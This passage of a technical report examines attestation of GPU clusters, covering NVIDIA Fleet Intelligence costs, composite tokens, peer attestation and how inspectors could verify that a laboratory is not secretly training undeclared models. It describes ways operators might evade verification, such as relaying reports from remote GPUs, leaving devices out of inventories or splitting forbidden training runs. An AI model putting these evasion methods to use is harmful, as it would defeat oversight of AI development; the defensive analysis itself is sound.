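A dishonest program in the virtual machine could still swap the report before the processor signs it, by fetching one from a GPU in another building. To prevent this, Targon relies on the processor's measurements, which show that an approved program collected the report. The program must also verify that the GPU that produced the report is the one it will use. NVIDIA's confidential mode can provide this, because the virtual machine and the GPU exchange keys and encrypt their traffic. If the program ties that key exchange to the GPU's attestation, an attacker between them can relay the messages but can't substitute a different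 GPU. The attested GPU might still be in another room, but it would be the one doing the computation.

Targon also ties each virtual machine to the internet address from which it first attested, to stop owners from moving it. This would add little in a training cluster, where the operator assigns the addresses. Patidar and colleagues say the design doesn't require trusting the validators. They don't list Targon's key broker among the trusted parts, but customers have to trust it because it holds the disk keys and decides which machines pass.

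Composite tokens combine results instead of reports. In Intel Trust Authority's preferred mode, a client collects a quote from the processor and a report from each GPU and sends them all to Intel. Intel checks the quote itself and normally forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA's verification service. Intel then issues one signed token with both sets of results. A request can cover up to eight GPUs. The token has an entry for each GPU and a single true-or-false result for all of them.

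This is verdict aggregation, but Intel and NVIDIA issue the verdicts, not machines in the cluster. The overall result covers only the GPUs in the request, so a host with eight GPUs could submit seven and might still receive "true". A verifier therefore has to count the entries and compare their device identifiers with its inventory.

The other is that a composite token doesn't prove its parts came from one machine. The client collects evidence from the processor and the GPUs separately, and Intel's documentation allows the GPU to be in a remote server. The sample token has the same nonce for both GPUs, but a common nonce shows only that the reports belong to the same session. To tie them to one machine, the verifier needs something like Targon's nesting, carried out by approved software.

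Neither system would work on a GB200 rack without changes. Both depend on Intel processors, while GB200 trays use NVIDIA's Grace CPUs. Intel has also validated its service only for H100 and B200 GPUs. The limit of eight GPUs would be less of an obstacle, since a GB200 tray has four.

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) address the machine's location more directly in *Proof of Cloud*. Attestation of a confidential virtual machine certifies its code but not where it runs. Location matters because chip makers exclude active hardware tampering from what their designs protect against, so a customer may trust a machine in a guarded data centre but not one in a stranger's garage. They bind the virtual machine's report to evidence from the host machine's TPM, so that a verifier can tell that both came from the same chassis. They show that this prevents relay attacks, including one in which a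 proxy mixes evidence from different machines.

A GB200 switch tray also has a TPM, but NVIDIA's guide describes no link between the TPM's quotes and the SPDM reports. A verifier could link them by hashing the five SPDM reports and using the result as the nonce for the quote. That would prove only that someone had the five reports before the TPM signed, and an attacker with components in two places could do this just as easily. Proof that the components are in the same tray has to come from a protected component that can identify its physical neighbours, or from keys that the components exchanged when someone trustworthy assembled the tray.

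### Vera Rubin: a whole rack as one system

The problem is larger for NVIDIA's next generation of racks. NVIDIA says that a Vera Rubin NVL72 has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and that its confidential computing covers the whole rack, so a customer can treat the rack as one protected machine. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* describes encryption of data on the links between chips and "hardware-level attestation".

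Passing reports from all 108 processors would not be enough for that, because they would show only that 108 healthy devices exist. The customer also needs to know that these devices are connected to one another and that no other device has joined them. A substituted GPU could be accepted as a legitimate member of the group and receive its share of the model and training data over the encrypted links. The switches also need to be checked, since they determine which GPUs can reach each other. NVIDIA has extended SPDM attestation to the NVLink 6 switch chip, which Vera Rubin racks use.

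At the CC Summit, a conference on confidential computing, two NVIDIA engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), spoke on 23 June 2026 about NVIDIA's "multi-node solution" for confidential computing. The published summary of the talk gives no details of how the solution works. They also discussed extending attestation to fleet monitoring and to out-of-band use, which normally means through management controllers instead of the host.

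Nertney and Gilson described three problems as open for the whole industry. One is that manufacturers implement the standards inconsistently. The GB200 switch tray is a small example within a single company, since it has two paths for signed measurements and requires a nonce on one command but not on another. Another problem is that standards for attestation policy have gaps. A policy is the rule that turns many separate results into a decision. For example, it determines whether to accept a rack if 71 GPUs pass and one doesn't report, or if one switch is a firmware version ahead of its neighbour during an update.

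The remaining problem is how to bind separate components into trusted subsystems so that relay and substitution attacks fail. NVIDIA makes the GPUs, CPUs and switches in a Vera Rubin rack and issues their certificates, so it is better placed than anyone to record at the factory which parts belong together. The record would need updating whenever a technician replaced a tray, and anyone authorized to update it could also register a substitute.

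## NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence: every server reports directly to one verifier

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service attests GPUs without a tree. A program on each server collects reports from that server's GPUs and sends them to a verifier that NVIDIA operates. Converge Digest (2026) reported on 13 May 2026 that the service was generally available. NVIDIA offers it free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre GPUs.

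Fleet Intelligence mostly monitors temperature, power, load and faults. It also offers attestation, which shows what a cluster can do when no machine has to verify another.

### From the GPU to the dashboard

The program on each server is called the agent. An attestation takes five steps:

1. An administrator installs the agent and enrols it with a token. According to NVIDIA's *Usage*, the agent gets back a credential and the addresses to which it sends its data and from which it obtains nonces.
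2. Once a day, the agent requests a signed attestation report from each GPU in its server.
3. For each GPU, it packages the report with the certificates, the nonce, and the versions of the driver and the VBIOS.
4. NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service checks this evidence against the reference values and returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence.
5. The result appears on the server's page in an online dashboard. Users can also start a check on demand.

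NVIDIA's side supplies the nonce, so the operator of a cluster can't stockpile reports.

NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes one agent per GPU server, each exporting its own data. In a GB200 cluster, each agent therefore collects data from two or four GPUs. The agent is an ordinary program on the host, so malware with administrator rights can stop it or falsify the temperatures it sends. But the malware can't forge a GPU's signature or affect reports from other servers.

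NVIDIA's *Configuration* lists a setting that turns attestation off and another that sets the interval between checks, which is 24 hours by default and at least five minutes. The agent sends a separate signal to show that it is running, so a server could still appear to be running long after its last attestation. Users therefore need to check the date of the last pass as well as the result. Even if nobody changes the agent or its settings, someone could install altered firmware and remove it between daily checks without being detected.

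Users also need their own inventory of GPUs so they can notice when one is missing from a report. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes describe a fault in which an agent sent no initial machine data if the driver software couldn't detect one of its server's GPUs. Since version 1.4, the agent sends data for the GPUs that are detected. That is better for monitoring, but a server with four GPUs can now report on only three. An earlier fault gave several GB200 GPUs the same serial number in the dashboard. The certificates in the evidence are a safer way to tell GPUs apart, because each GPU has its own.

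Attestation covers fewer GPUs than monitoring does:

| GPU generation | Monitoring | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere and Ada Lovelace | Yes | No |
| Hopper, such as the H100 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell, such as the GB200 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes |

NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* adds that Fleet Intelligence attests only systems that are not in confidential-computing mode. Systems in that mode, including Hopper GPUs, can attest in other ways, such as through Intel Trust Authority. A company with both H100s and GB200s would therefore need two procedures to attest its whole fleet.

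### What direct collection costs

If *n* GPUs each send a report of *r* bytes, the verifier receives

traffic = *n* · *r*

If each report requires *s* signature checks of *t* seconds each, and the verifier has *c* processor cores, checking takes

time = *n* · *s* · *t* / *c*

This example uses a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. NVIDIA's documentation for the agent lists the fields of the evidence but not their size, so *r* has to be estimated. The evidence contains two to four kilobytes of hashes and five certificates of up to about a kilobyte each. Encoding it as text makes it a third longer, so ten kilobytes is a reasonable round figure for *r*.

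For *s*, three signatures are specific to each GPU: those on the report, the attestation certificate and the device identity certificate. Many GPUs share the certificates further up the chain, so the verifier can check those once and store the result. As before, *t* is roughly a millisecond for an ECDSA signature on a server processor.

With these values, the traffic is 1 GB, which takes 0.8 seconds at 10 gigabits per second. Checking takes 300 seconds of processor time, or about five seconds on 64 cores.

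The conclusion would hold even if these estimates were far off. If reports were ten times as long, they would take eight seconds to arrive. If the verifier cached nothing and checked 20 signatures for every GPU, it would need about half a minute.

The GPUs don't have to report all at once, either. Spreading the work over the interval between checks makes it smaller still:

| | A check every 5 minutes | A check every 24 hours |
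|---|---|---|
| Reports per second | 333 | 1.2 |
| Average traffic | 27 Mbit/s | 93 kbit/s |
| Processor cores in use | 1 | less than 0.01 |

So one core could check 100,000 GPUs as often as Fleet Intelligence allows. A tree that sent up only verdicts would save the verifier 300 seconds of processor time per round, which costs less than a cent at typical cloud prices, but the verifier would have to trust every interior node. A tree that relayed the reports unchanged would not save the verifier any processor time.

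For comparison, low-power sensor radios typically carry 250 kilobits per second, so sending 1 GB over one would take almost nine hours, although a sensor's report would be much shorter than a GPU's.

A tree can still reduce the number of connections. With four GPUs per server, 100,000 GPUs need 25,000 agents, which might all try to connect at once after a power cut. NVIDIA's agent avoids this by waiting for a random time before it starts attesting. According to a comment in its code, the delay is meant to prevent a "thundering herd".

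A tree is also useful for components that can't reach the verifier directly, such as the chips behind the management controller in a GB200 switch tray.

### About a second for each server

The formulas cover the verifier's work but not the time a device needs to produce a report. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) measured the whole procedure on a server with an Intel confidential virtual machine and one NVIDIA H200 GPU. The time from when the virtual machine began the attestation until the result came back averaged 1.16 seconds over 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.03 seconds.

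ENCLAVEX, the platform being tested, also attests the application inside the virtual machine. A module in the operating system measures the application and signs the result before the application receives any decryption keys. This took another 0.015 seconds on average, which added only about 1 per cent to the time.

The conditions favoured a short time. The verifier ran on the same host, which removed network delays, and the host already had copies of Intel's certificates. The processor was a pre-production model whose certificates led to a different Intel root key, so Schambach and colleagues skipped verifying the processor's signature. They also skipped any GPU measurements that their verifier didn't recognise. A server in Fleet Intelligence, however, has no confidential virtual machine to attest, which should save time.

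A verifier would need more than 32 hours to attest 100,000 such systems one after another at 1.16 seconds each. But each GPU signs with its own key, independently of its neighbours, so all of them can work at the same time. A round then takes about as long as the slowest device takes, plus the verifier's five seconds. On a daily schedule, only one or two attestations would be in progress at any moment.

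Schambach and colleagues don't say how much of the 1.16 seconds the verifier used. In the worst case, if it was busy the whole time, 64 cores would take half an hour to check 100,000 systems, which still fits easily into a day.

A deep tree loses some of this parallelism if parents wait for their children to report, as they do in SEDA and LISA-s. The wait would be short in a cluster, but direct collection avoids it.

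### Reference files, revocation checks and outages

The remaining costs come from the services on which the verifier depends. None of them would disappear if the reports arrived over a tree.

Drivers and VBIOS versions have separate reference files, so a fleet with five drivers and eight VBIOS versions needs 13 files rather than one for each of the 40 possible combinations. The verifier should keep copies of these files, because downloading a driver file and a VBIOS file for every GPU would take 200,000 requests per round.

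Old firmware creates more trouble than mixed firmware. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users to switch to a valid version if NVIDIA revokes the reference file for their driver or VBIOS. A revocation could therefore make thousands of GPUs fail verification on the same day without an attack on any of them. Verification also fails when a certificate has expired, which the guide lists as a common error. In Intel's published sample result, the GPU's own certificates last until the year 9999, but those for the VBIOS reference file expire in October 2027 and those for the driver file in December 2027. Unless NVIDIA renews the files, a cluster that stays on those versions will start to fail verification in October 2027.

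The results of revocation checks are harder to store than reference files. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes a service that reports the current status of each device identity certificate. Since every GPU has a different certificate, 100,000 GPUs require at least 100,000 answers. Spread over a day, that is little more than one query per second, but to finish a round in five seconds, a verifier would have to send 20,000 per second. It could reuse answers from the day before, but it might then accept a GPU whose certificate NVIDIA had since revoked.

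The example query in the same documentation is a poor model for a verifier. It sends no nonce and does not verify the signature on the response, so an attacker on the network could replace "revoked" with "good". NVIDIA's verifier checks both the nonce and the signature, according to the results that Intel publishes.

NVIDIA also limits how many requests it accepts. It announced that from 15 August 2025 its attestation services would require a key identifying the customer and would slow down requests without one. The terms of the free research version, last revised in January 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025), do not guarantee availability and forbid use in production. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the Remote Attestation Service promises that the service will handle "large data centers with thousands of GPUs" without slowing down. That is well below 100,000, and NVIDIA gives no measurements.

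An outage would affect every GPU at once. Intel warns customers that if NVIDIA's service is slow or unavailable, Intel Trust Authority returns an error instead of a result, and the nonce may expire before the service recovers. NVIDIA's status page lists the attestation, reference-file and revocation services separately, so any of the three might fail alone. In June 2025 NVIDIA repaired a fault in NGC, the cloud platform that the Fleet Intelligence dashboard now runs on.

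When a GPU has no result, the verifier should record it as unchecked, keep the signed report and finish the verification later. If the verifier treated missing results as signs of compromise, a fault at NVIDIA would make the whole cluster appear compromised. Treating those GPUs as healthy would let an attacker avoid detection by blocking the connection. The verifier can still tell when the GPU signed the report, provided it recorded when it issued the nonce and when the report arrived.

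### Relying on NVIDIA's verdict

Checking reports at a single verifier outside the cluster is safer than checking them on thousands of management controllers inside it. But Fleet Intelligence users see only the verifier's conclusion. Anyone who took control of the Remote Attestation Service could make altered GPUs pass verification in every cluster that relied on it.

NVIDIA runs the service in a protected environment that can itself attest, and the service signs its results so that customers can detect any changes made in transit. Since version 1.5, Fleet Intelligence can produce an inventory report as a PDF with NVIDIA's digital signature. The signature proves that NVIDIA issued the document, but readers can't repeat the checks without the GPUs' own signed reports.

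A customer can avoid relying on the verdict by checking those reports itself. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to nvattest, a command-line attestation tool, describes how to save evidence from a GPU or switch to a file and verify it later on another computer. The tool verifies evidence locally unless the user selects NVIDIA's service. It accepts the customer's own rules, such as requiring secure boot to be on and debugging to be off. Google has written a separate open-source tool. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* shows how to generate a nonce and collect the evidence in one step, then verify the evidence in another.

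A "local" verifier should run on the customer's own trusted computer. If it runs on the server being checked, outside any protected environment, malware on that server can make it report a pass. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends the company's cloud service as the option with the highest security. The service is more secure than a verifier on a compromised server, but the same argument doesn't apply to a verifier on a separate machine, which receives the same evidence and doesn't depend on NVIDIA to judge it correctly.

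Local verification still depends on NVIDIA for the reference files, the revocation status and the root certificate. Intel's local verifier for GPUs also gets the reference files and revocation status from NVIDIA. On an isolated network, a local verifier can fail because it can't reach the revocation service. For these sites, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a system on the customer's premises that stores copies of the reference files and revocation data. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it.

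Customers who run their own verifier may still rely on NVIDIA to judge the evidence. Trustee, an open-source verifier that customers can host themselves, sends GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service by default when set up according to NVIDIA's instructions. Independent software can also lag behind the hardware. Trustee was the verifier in the ENCLAVEX tests, and its incomplete support for the H200 forced Schambach and colleagues to skip some measurements.

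Relying on NVIDIA for reference files is easier to accept than relying on it for a verdict. NVIDIA makes the chip and its root of trust, so a customer who believes the signatures already trusts the company to some extent. Reference files are also the same for everyone. A customer can store them, compare them with other customers' copies and show later which values NVIDIA approved. A false verdict about one GPU leaves no such evidence unless someone has kept the report.

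### Several verifiers for one report

More than one verifier can check the same signed report, which addresses both the false verdict and the outage. For 100,000 GPUs, each of three verifiers would receive 1 GB and spend five seconds checking it.

Each verifier has to know that the report is fresh, but the GPUs don't have to sign three times. The verifiers can choose random numbers N₁, N₂ and N₃ and combine them into one nonce:

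N = H(N₁ ‖ N₂ ‖ N₃)

Each verifier recomputes the hash to confirm that its own number was included. Nobody could have known N before that verifier disclosed its number, so the report must have been made after the disclosure, even if the other two verifiers are dishonest.

The customer then has to decide how to combine three results. If all three must pass a GPU, one honest verifier is enough to stop a false pass, but a single outage prevents any result. If two passes are enough, the system still works after losing one verifier, and a dishonest one can't decide the outcome alone.

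All three would still use NVIDIA's reference files, so if NVIDIA published a file that approved malicious firmware, all three would accept that firmware. They could at least compare hashes of the files to detect whether NVIDIA had given them different ones.

### Servers that attest each other

*Careful Whisper* (Kocaoğullar, Petri and colleagues, 2025) describes an attestation protocol that needs no central verifier. It is designed for networks with no central operator, such as self-driving cars from different manufacturers that train a model together. Each node uses a protected environment, such as a confidential virtual machine, to attest other nodes.

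If every node attested every other node directly, a network of *n* nodes would need *n*² − *n* attestations, or about 625 million for the 25,000 servers in the example. Careful Whisper reduces the number by making trust transitive. If A has attested B, and B has attested C, A accepts B's result for C instead of attesting C itself.

This information spreads by gossip, which means that each node regularly exchanges what it knows with a few others. When two nodes meet, the following happens inside their protected environments:

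1. They open an encrypted connection. Each sends its identity, the attestation protocols it supports and a compact summary of the nodes it already trusts.
2. The first node looks for the second on its own list of trusted nodes. If the second is missing, the first attests it and records which criteria it met.
3. The second node uses the summary to work out which trusted nodes the first doesn't know about, and sends those entries. The first adds them to its list without attesting them.
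4. The two nodes swap roles.

The summary is a Bloom filter, a row of *m* bits that all start at 0. For every entry on the list, *k* hash functions each pick a position, and the node sets the bits there to 1. Anyone can then test for an entry by looking at its *k* positions. If one of them is 0, the entry is certainly missing. If all are 1, it is probably present, but other entries may have set those bits. With *n* entries, the probability of this error is about

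(1 − e^(−*kn*/*m*))^*k*

With ten bits per entry and seven hash functions, the false-positive rate is just under 1 per cent, and a summary of 25,000 servers takes up 31 kilobytes. A false positive makes the second node hold back an entry that the first one lacks, so the first receives that entry later. It can't make the first node trust anything it shouldn't.

In the best case, the network needs 2*n* attestations, or 50,000 for 25,000 servers. Kocaoğullar and colleagues reach this number by having nodes join one at a time. Each new node attests one existing member and is attested by one, and the next node joins only after every member has heard about the newcomer. At 1.16 seconds per attestation, 25,000 servers would need more than eight hours to join this way, even if each node's two attestations ran simultaneously. In practice, nodes gossip in parallel and use more than 2*n* attestations.

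They tested the protocol in a simulator on four kinds of network, from random graphs to one in which every node was linked to every other. With 200 nodes, a round of gossip took 0.158 seconds and used about 21.5 kibibytes of messages. A cluster has over a hundred times as many servers, so these figures are weak evidence of how long gossip would take to reach all of them.

Careful Whisper's basic protocol protects against the software-only attacker only if the code in each protected environment has no flaws. SEDA makes the same assumption about its interior nodes, but a stolen key endangers only one branch of its tree. In Careful Whisper, a node with extracted keys could add altered machines to its list, and gossip would spread the false entries to the entire network. Kocaoğullar and colleagues add an extension to limit what such an attacker can do.

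Peer attestation also works poorly for an outside verifier. The lists contain each node's identity and the criteria it met, but not signed reports, so the verifier would have to attest one server and trust its list. The servers could attach the signed reports to the entries, but then every server would receive the full 1 GB and the cluster would move 25 TB in total, when a single verifier needs only 1 GB.

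Attestation between peers is more useful for helping servers decide whether to work with each other. A server that is about to send part of a model to another could check its list and proceed even if NVIDIA's service was down. The entries would need expiry dates, because a server that was healthy when a peer attested it may have changed since. Careful Whisper allows them but leaves the choice to whoever sets the rules for the network.

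## Outside inspection: when the cluster's operator is the suspect

An owner can use a service such as Fleet Intelligence to find out whether anyone has tampered with its GPUs, but a regulator or a rival state wants to know whether the owner is telling the truth. Suppose a laboratory with 100,000 GPUs has promised to put every large model through outside safety tests, and an inspector has to confirm that the laboratory isn't training an undeclared one. The laboratory controls the building, the network and every interior node, so it sees each request arrive and chooses which machine answers.

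SEDA and SANA both assume a trusted operator, and they give it jobs that an inspector can't leave to a suspect:

| Job | In SEDA and SANA | In an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying the devices' keys | The operator does it | Someone independent of the operator must do it |
| Approving software | The operator signs code certificates or a list of hashes | The inspector must check the reference values itself |
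| Deciding which devices belong | The operator admits them | The inspector needs its own inventory |
| Guarding the hardware | The operator deploys it and has no motive to attack it | The inspector needs cameras, seals or visits |

Under SEDA, a dishonest operator can certify the forbidden software. SANA still withstands dishonest interior nodes, but the operator supplies K, the combined public key. If the operator leaves 5,000 GPUs out of K, the verifier's equation still holds without their signatures. The inspector then has sound proof that 95,000 GPUs run approved software, but no evidence that the other 5,000 exist.

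NVIDIA's certificates and reference values partly solve this problem, because the operator can't fake a GPU or approve its own firmware. An inspector who trusts NVIDIA is therefore in a better position than SEDA's verifier would be.

### When the inspector distrusts the manufacturer too

A rival state may not trust NVIDIA. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers cases in which a government organises chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users to deceive an inspector. It describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside the AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached from outside, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies.

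The method closest to attestation uses the chips' own features. It needs secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, and a signing key that the operator can't read. Normally the chip's designer approves the software. If the inspector distrusts the designer, someone has to revoke the designer's authority to sign updates and transfer it to a party the inspector accepts.

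Reference values also need a new source. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator and the inspector create them together, by emulating the start-up of a compliant chip inside a protected environment that keeps the operator's code private. The inspector also has to confirm that the chips match their published design and that the design has no backdoor. To check that the chips match the design, a laboratory could strip a random sample of them layer by layer and scan each layer with an electron microscope. This destroys the sampled chips, and a modern chip can have up to 100 layers.

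Even honest manufacturers ship security technologies with flaws. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. People with physical access have also extracted attestation keys from commercial processors, and an operator under inspection has that access to every chip it owns, for as long as it likes. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) name key extraction as the main security problem for chips that attest to their own location, since anyone with the key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere.

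Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but not those in the hardware. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. They conclude that without a major effort, checks built into AI chips will probably remain possible to circumvent.

### From firmware to workloads

The inspector most wants to know what job a GPU is running, but an attestation report covers the GPU's firmware and not its job. A workload certificate would cover the job. It is a statement, signed by the chips, of how they produced a result. For example, it could confirm that particular code and data produced a model, or that a particular model wrote a text.

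Workload certificates get round the lack of reference values for private training code by checking the system software, which the inspector can approve in advance, and letting that software observe the private code. In the outline that Baker and colleagues give, a job would run as follows:

1. Secure boot ensures that the chips start with the approved system software.
2. The operator loads a job and declares whether it will train a model or use one. It also declares where the model's weights, the training data and the users' data will be in memory or in network traffic.
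3. The system software compares the declaration with the code and with what happens during the run. In training, for instance, the weights should take part in the operations by which chips combine their results, and they should be the cluster's main output at the end.
4. The software checks whether the model has the required properties, such as a passing result on a safety test. It can also sign a log and leave the tests to a protected machine.
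5. The inspector receives the certificates and confirms that none is missing.

Step 3 is unsolved. An operator could disguise forbidden weights as harmless output, or generate training data inside the cluster so that it never appears as input. Developers have released a limited open-source version of workload certificates, but no version yet withstands deliberate disguise.

For step 5, the chips could keep a protected count of the certificates they have made, so that the operator can't delete one unnoticed. They could also stop working at full speed unless the inspector regularly confirms receipt. Alternatively, the inspector could add up the computing time that the certificates cover. In a 30-day month, 100,000 GPUs have 72 million GPU-hours. If the certificates account for 68 million, the operator has to explain the remaining 4 million, which is about what 5,500 GPUs could do in the month.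 This check works only if the inspector knows how many GPUs there are.

The system software must also stay in place between checks. To ensure this, Baker and colleagues suggest a hardware counter that advances whenever the chip runs without properly signed firmware, or attestation requests sent at random times that leave the operator no time to switch back to it.

### Clusters that mix compliant and non-compliant chips

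Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could build a cluster in which some chips follow the certificate protocol and others don't. Suppose 90,000 of the laboratory's GPUs run the approved software and 10,000 run something else. The 10,000 could exchange data without logging it. A non-compliant CPU could also send unlogged instructions to a compliant GPU. All 90,000 attestation reports would still be genuine and would pass.

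One defence is for every compliant chip to work with another chip only after receiving proof, signed by the inspector, that the other chip runs the protocol. Another is for the CPU that directs the job to include the identity of every participating chip in the certificate, so that the inspector could notice an extra or missing one. Either way, the chips must prevent anyone from swapping a partner after the first check, for example by encrypting their traffic with keys that only the approved chips hold.

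As with the peer checks in Careful Whisper, the inspector would still need evidence of its own about each chip.

Today's equipment makes the second defence difficult. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) that a server's CPU can detect only its own connections, and that network cards and switches can detect only the devices plugged into them. Management software has more complete information, but the operator runs it. Encrypted links between chips, which NVIDIA has announced for its Vera Rubin racks, would provide part of what the first defence needs.

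O'Gara and colleagues also describe an easier attack. An operator could split a forbidden training run between clusters that are supposed to be separate, each training on different data. The clusters would then need to exchange only averaged updates to the model. A few compromised devices could carry these between them, so a defence that holds for 99.9 per cent of the devices might still fail.

### Devices that never report

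A signature is evidence about the device that made it. If the laboratory keeps a row of racks out of the attestation system, the reports from the other racks will look the same as they would if that row didn't exist. Similarly, O'Gara and colleagues point out that training records are complete only if the inspector knows which devices were in the cluster, because otherwise the operator can report selectively.

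Swarm protocols exclude this problem by definition. Even *ESAU*, which dates from October 2026, defines secure attestation in terms of the devices their owner has authenticated. A GPU the owner never authenticated is not part of the swarm, so the protocol can succeed without it.

An independent inventory has to begin outside the cluster. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, observe that inspectors can confirm the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there. The US agency that enforces export controls has licence applications and export filings, but these show what companies have shipped over time, not what is in a building today. Only certain approved data centres must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

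Tracking new chips from the factory looks feasible. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and that only three make the high-bandwidth memory they use. A registry could record each chip's public key and serial number before it leaves the factory, then log every sale, repair and scrapping. Records of existing chips have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but could identify the data centres housing only 15 per cent of the total.

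The inspector then has to compare the record with what is in the building. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure declared chips stay in place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as possible today, but notes that they take a lot of labour and don't provide continuous monitoring. It cites as a model the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines accounts of declared nuclear material with visits, remote cameras and satellite images.

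Counting servers isn't enough to verify a cluster, because some could be fake. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment already shipped. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during an inspection.

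Attestation helps an inspector because a replica can't sign a fresh nonce. The inspector could pick a server, disconnect it from the network and request a report directly, so that the server can't pass the request to a genuine GPU elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest requiring the operator to send back particular chips at short notice. An operator that has moved a chip abroad would struggle to produce it, and the inspector can examine a returned chip for signs of tampering.

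If the operator might have stolen keys, the inspector would want to recognise a chip without relying on those keys. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured tiny differences in how long each part of a GPU takes to reach memory. The pattern stayed stable for six hours under full load and distinguished two GPUs without error. But the two were different models, so the experiment is weak evidence that the method can distinguish thousands of GPUs of the same model. An operator can also refuse to run the test.

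Taking inventory of a known data centre does not reveal hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. As forbidden training comes to need less computing power, they expect the search for hidden chips to become unworkable before any other part of an agreement does. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because many small sites may soon be able to train one model together.

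### What a combined result can hide

Confidentiality is the best argument for aggregation in an inspection. A laboratory might reasonably refuse to show a rival state its network layout or software versions, since both would help someone plan an attack. The factory owner in SEDA's example has the same concern about an outside maintenance firm. SEDA gives the verifier only two totals. SANA hides the network's layout. When every device passes, it also hides which approved version each one runs, although the verifier receives the list of approved hashes.

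The inspector, however, needs to know which devices the result covers. If the laboratory declares only 95,000 of its 100,000 GPUs, SEDA's two totals both come to 94,999 and the test passes. If it declares all 100,000 but uses GPUs in another country to respond in place of 5,000 of them, both totals come to 99,999 and the test still passes.

SANA can do better if the inspector computes K from its own inventory, because a valid combined signature then covers every key on the inspector's list except those marked absent. The inspector still doesn't learn how the devices are connected or which approved version each one runs. But it must already have the list of devices, so an operator that wants to hide even its number of GPUs can't satisfy an inspector that needs full coverage.

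This arrangement would protect very little for GPUs. An attestation report consists largely of hashes of firmware that NVIDIA ships to all its customers. It contains no map of the network and none of the models, data or code that Baker and colleagues most want to keep secret.

Workload certificates could expose such secrets, but the operator can protect them without having untrusted interior nodes summarise the certificates. Baker and colleagues describe small "trusted clusters" for which the inspector supplies and guards the chips, while the operator controls the room and limits what information leaves it. The operator could send every certificate in full to such a cluster, which could then release only a yes or no. That answer would be as short as SEDA's and reveal less, and the cluster would have examined all the evidence before giving it.

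### How many items to check

A verifier can check every GPU's signature in seconds. Opening a server, examining a returned chip or rerunning part of a training job takes far longer, so the inspector has to choose a sample.

If a fraction *p* of the items are false, one random pick turns out honest with probability 1 − *p*. All of *k* independent picks turn out honest with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of finding at least one false item is

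1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses *p* = 0.1 per cent and *k* = 3,200. Since 0.999^3,200 is about 0.04, the inspector has a 96 per cent chance of catching the operator. The total number of items doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,200 checks give the same chance for a million items as for 100,000.

In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, 0.1 per cent is 100 GPUs. Smaller violations are harder to find, but an inspector who returns with a fresh sample can make up for this if the violation continues:

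| False GPUs out of 100,000 | Chance of detection in one round of 3,200 checks | Chance in ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 27% | 96% |
| 1 | 3% | 27% |

The calculation assumes each check always exposes a false item. If inspectors recognise a replica server only half the time, the 96 per cent falls to 80. It also assumes the sample comes from a complete list. An inspector who draws serial numbers from the operator's own records will never draw a GPU the operator left out, however large the sample.

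SEDA has a sampling option too. The verifier sends a sample size with its nonce, and a fixed function of each device's identity and the session identifier determines which devices must respond. Each parent can compute the same function, so it can detect when a selected child doesn't respond. Asokan and colleagues calculate that in swarms of more than 100,000 devices, about 9 per cent need to respond for a confidence level of 95 per cent and a confidence interval of 1 per cent.

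Those figures are for estimating the percentage of healthy devices to within one percentage point. The standard formula gives a sample of about 8,760 for 100,000 devices and 9,510 for a million, so less than 1 per cent of the larger swarm needs to be sampled. The SEDA paper overstates the result when it describes the sample as assurance that all devices are sound. If 100 of 100,000 devices are altered, the swarm is 99.9 per cent healthy, and an estimate could be accurate to within a point without revealing them. However, a random sample of 8,760 would almost always include at least one of the 100.

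SEDA relies on protected code in the device at the root of its tree to generate the session identifier correctly, but that code may not be trustworthy when the operator is the suspect. An operator that had subverted the root could try one identifier after another until the resulting sample missed every altered device. With 100 altered devices and a 9 per cent sample, this would take about 12,500 attempts on average, which a computer could make easily. The inspector should therefore choose the sample, and only after the operator has committed to its records.

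### Recording everything that crosses the boundary

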